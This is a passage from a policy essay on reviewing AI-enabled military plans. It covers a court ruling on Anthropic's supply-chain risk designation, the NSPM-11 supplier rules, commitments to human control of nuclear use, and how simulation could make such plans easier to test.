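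Part of the appeals court's reasoning would apply to almost any supplier. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains that the court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates. A company that sets no usage limits could also change how a plan works through such updates, including by accident.

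There are good arguments for and against letting a supplier decide how its model is used. The supplier cannot see the strait plan and does not answer to voters, and people could die if its model refused a task halfway through an operation. But the supplier probably knows better than any officer where its model fails. The government could keep the decision about use and still require the command to obtain the supplier's warnings, and to record why it went ahead despite one.

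NSPM-11, which Trump signed three months after the designation, sets general rules for suppliers. Agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can block the use of an AI system that US forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may allow exceptions for up to a year and must report each exception to two of the President's advisers within 30 days. Under the memorandum, the defence secretary and the heads of the intelligence agencies also had 120 days to change their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors.

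The clause on modifications could help with review, because if the government has to approve each material change, it could run its tests at that point, although the memorandum doesn't define "material" either. The clause on preventing use prevents a company from stopping a use it considers dangerous, which leaves the government's own reviewers as the main check. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) notes that the memorandum's ban on unauthorised surveillance, which is close to one of Anthropic's two limits, has no dedicated enforcement and depends on commanders and agency heads.

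As a practical safeguard, the command could keep a fixed version of the model that the supplier cannot alter, with a written statement of its known faults. However, this version would gradually become outdated and would lack corrections that the supplier had sent to other customers. Buying from several vendors protects against one company's refusal, but switching vendors is a larger change than a fortnightly update. Any plan that relied on Claude needs new tests with the model that replaces Claude.

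### Human control of nuclear use

Nuclear plans can also involve AI. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first such statement by the two countries' leaders. It is a political commitment with no inspections and no agreed definition of control, and neither government appears to have withdrawn it. After Trump met Xi in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Officials could use those talks to define what the 2024 statement requires.

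The US defence authorisation act for 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, has a firmer legal basis. Section 1638 makes it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a President's decision requires "positive human actions". This statement of policy provides no penalty, but it should still stand because a presidential memorandum cannot repeal an act of Congress.

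NSPM-11 probably ended a more detailed ban, unless the classified annex or a separate military order preserves it. The framework that accompanied Biden's earlier memorandum, NSM-25, barred agencies from using AI to take humans out of actions critical to informing and carrying out a President's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", and its public text does not mention nuclear weapons.

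The word "informing" addressed a problem that the other two commitments address less clearly. A President could make the final decision based on a software-generated warning and a list of options ranked by software. A human would then control the decision in the sense of the 2024 statement, but would have little chance to notice an error in either the warning or the list.

A state could also mistake a strike under an AI-enabled plan for the start of a nuclear attack. Suppose the state beside the strait had nuclear weapons, and a decision-support system recommended striking a coastal radar that was guiding the state's attack boats. If the radar also provided warning of a nuclear attack, the state's leaders might think one had begun. A reviewer could catch this risk by comparing the conventional targets with a list of nuclear-related sites, but would need clearance for both. Secrecy like that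 which kept SIOP planners from seeing one another's work could prevent the comparison.

### Why AI-enabled plans may be easier to review

Reviewers may well find AI-enabled plans easier to review and change than the SIOP. They can simulate the plan, read logs of how the system behaved and have someone change the settings easily. Carl Kaysen's smaller attack of 1961 would have needed new target lists, routes and orders for bomber crews. In the strait, a technician can change the recognition score in a minute, run the plan again and compare the results.

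For example, an analyst with a simulator could test the two-day estimate for merchant shipping in an afternoon. If ships took nine days to clear the strait, automatic fire would cause an average of 1.4 more wrongful attacks over the extra seven days, assuming 2,000 civilian tracks a day and an error rate of 1 in 10,000. In the same afternoon, the analyst could show what would happen if the drones waited for an operator's approval until the ninth day. Nobody at the Pentagon in 1961 could have tested an assumption in the SIOP so quickly.

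Planning ahead may allow better judgement than deciding on the spot. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous systems, modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. Commanders would first work with the system in trials and simulations. Engineers would slow down fast decisions and speed up slow ones so that people could follow each step before authorising it. The comparison with medicine is limited because a patient accepts a risk to himself, whereas military force can endanger people who never agreed to the risk, such as the crew of a fishing boat.

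A simulation is also only as accurate as its assumptions. For years, the SIOP's planners calculated damage with methods that ignored fire, and a computer model built on those methods would have ignored it too, even if it ran thousands of times a day. If the team that wrote the strait plan also builds the simulator, it may use the same two-day estimate in both. Independent analysts would need to be able to change the simulator's assumptions as well as run it.

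The ease of changing permissions has another drawback, since an officer can widen one as easily as a reviewer can narrow it. Other parts of the plan would take months or years to revise, including the agreement to use a neighbour's airfields, the crews' training and the contracts for forty drones.

Changing the settings themselves, however, does not require the kind of work that Moltke cited in 1914, when he objected that a new German plan would mean rescheduling trains. If a simulation shows that a recognition score is too low and the command still uses it a month later without giving a new reason, reviewers can rule out the difficulty of changing it as an explanation.
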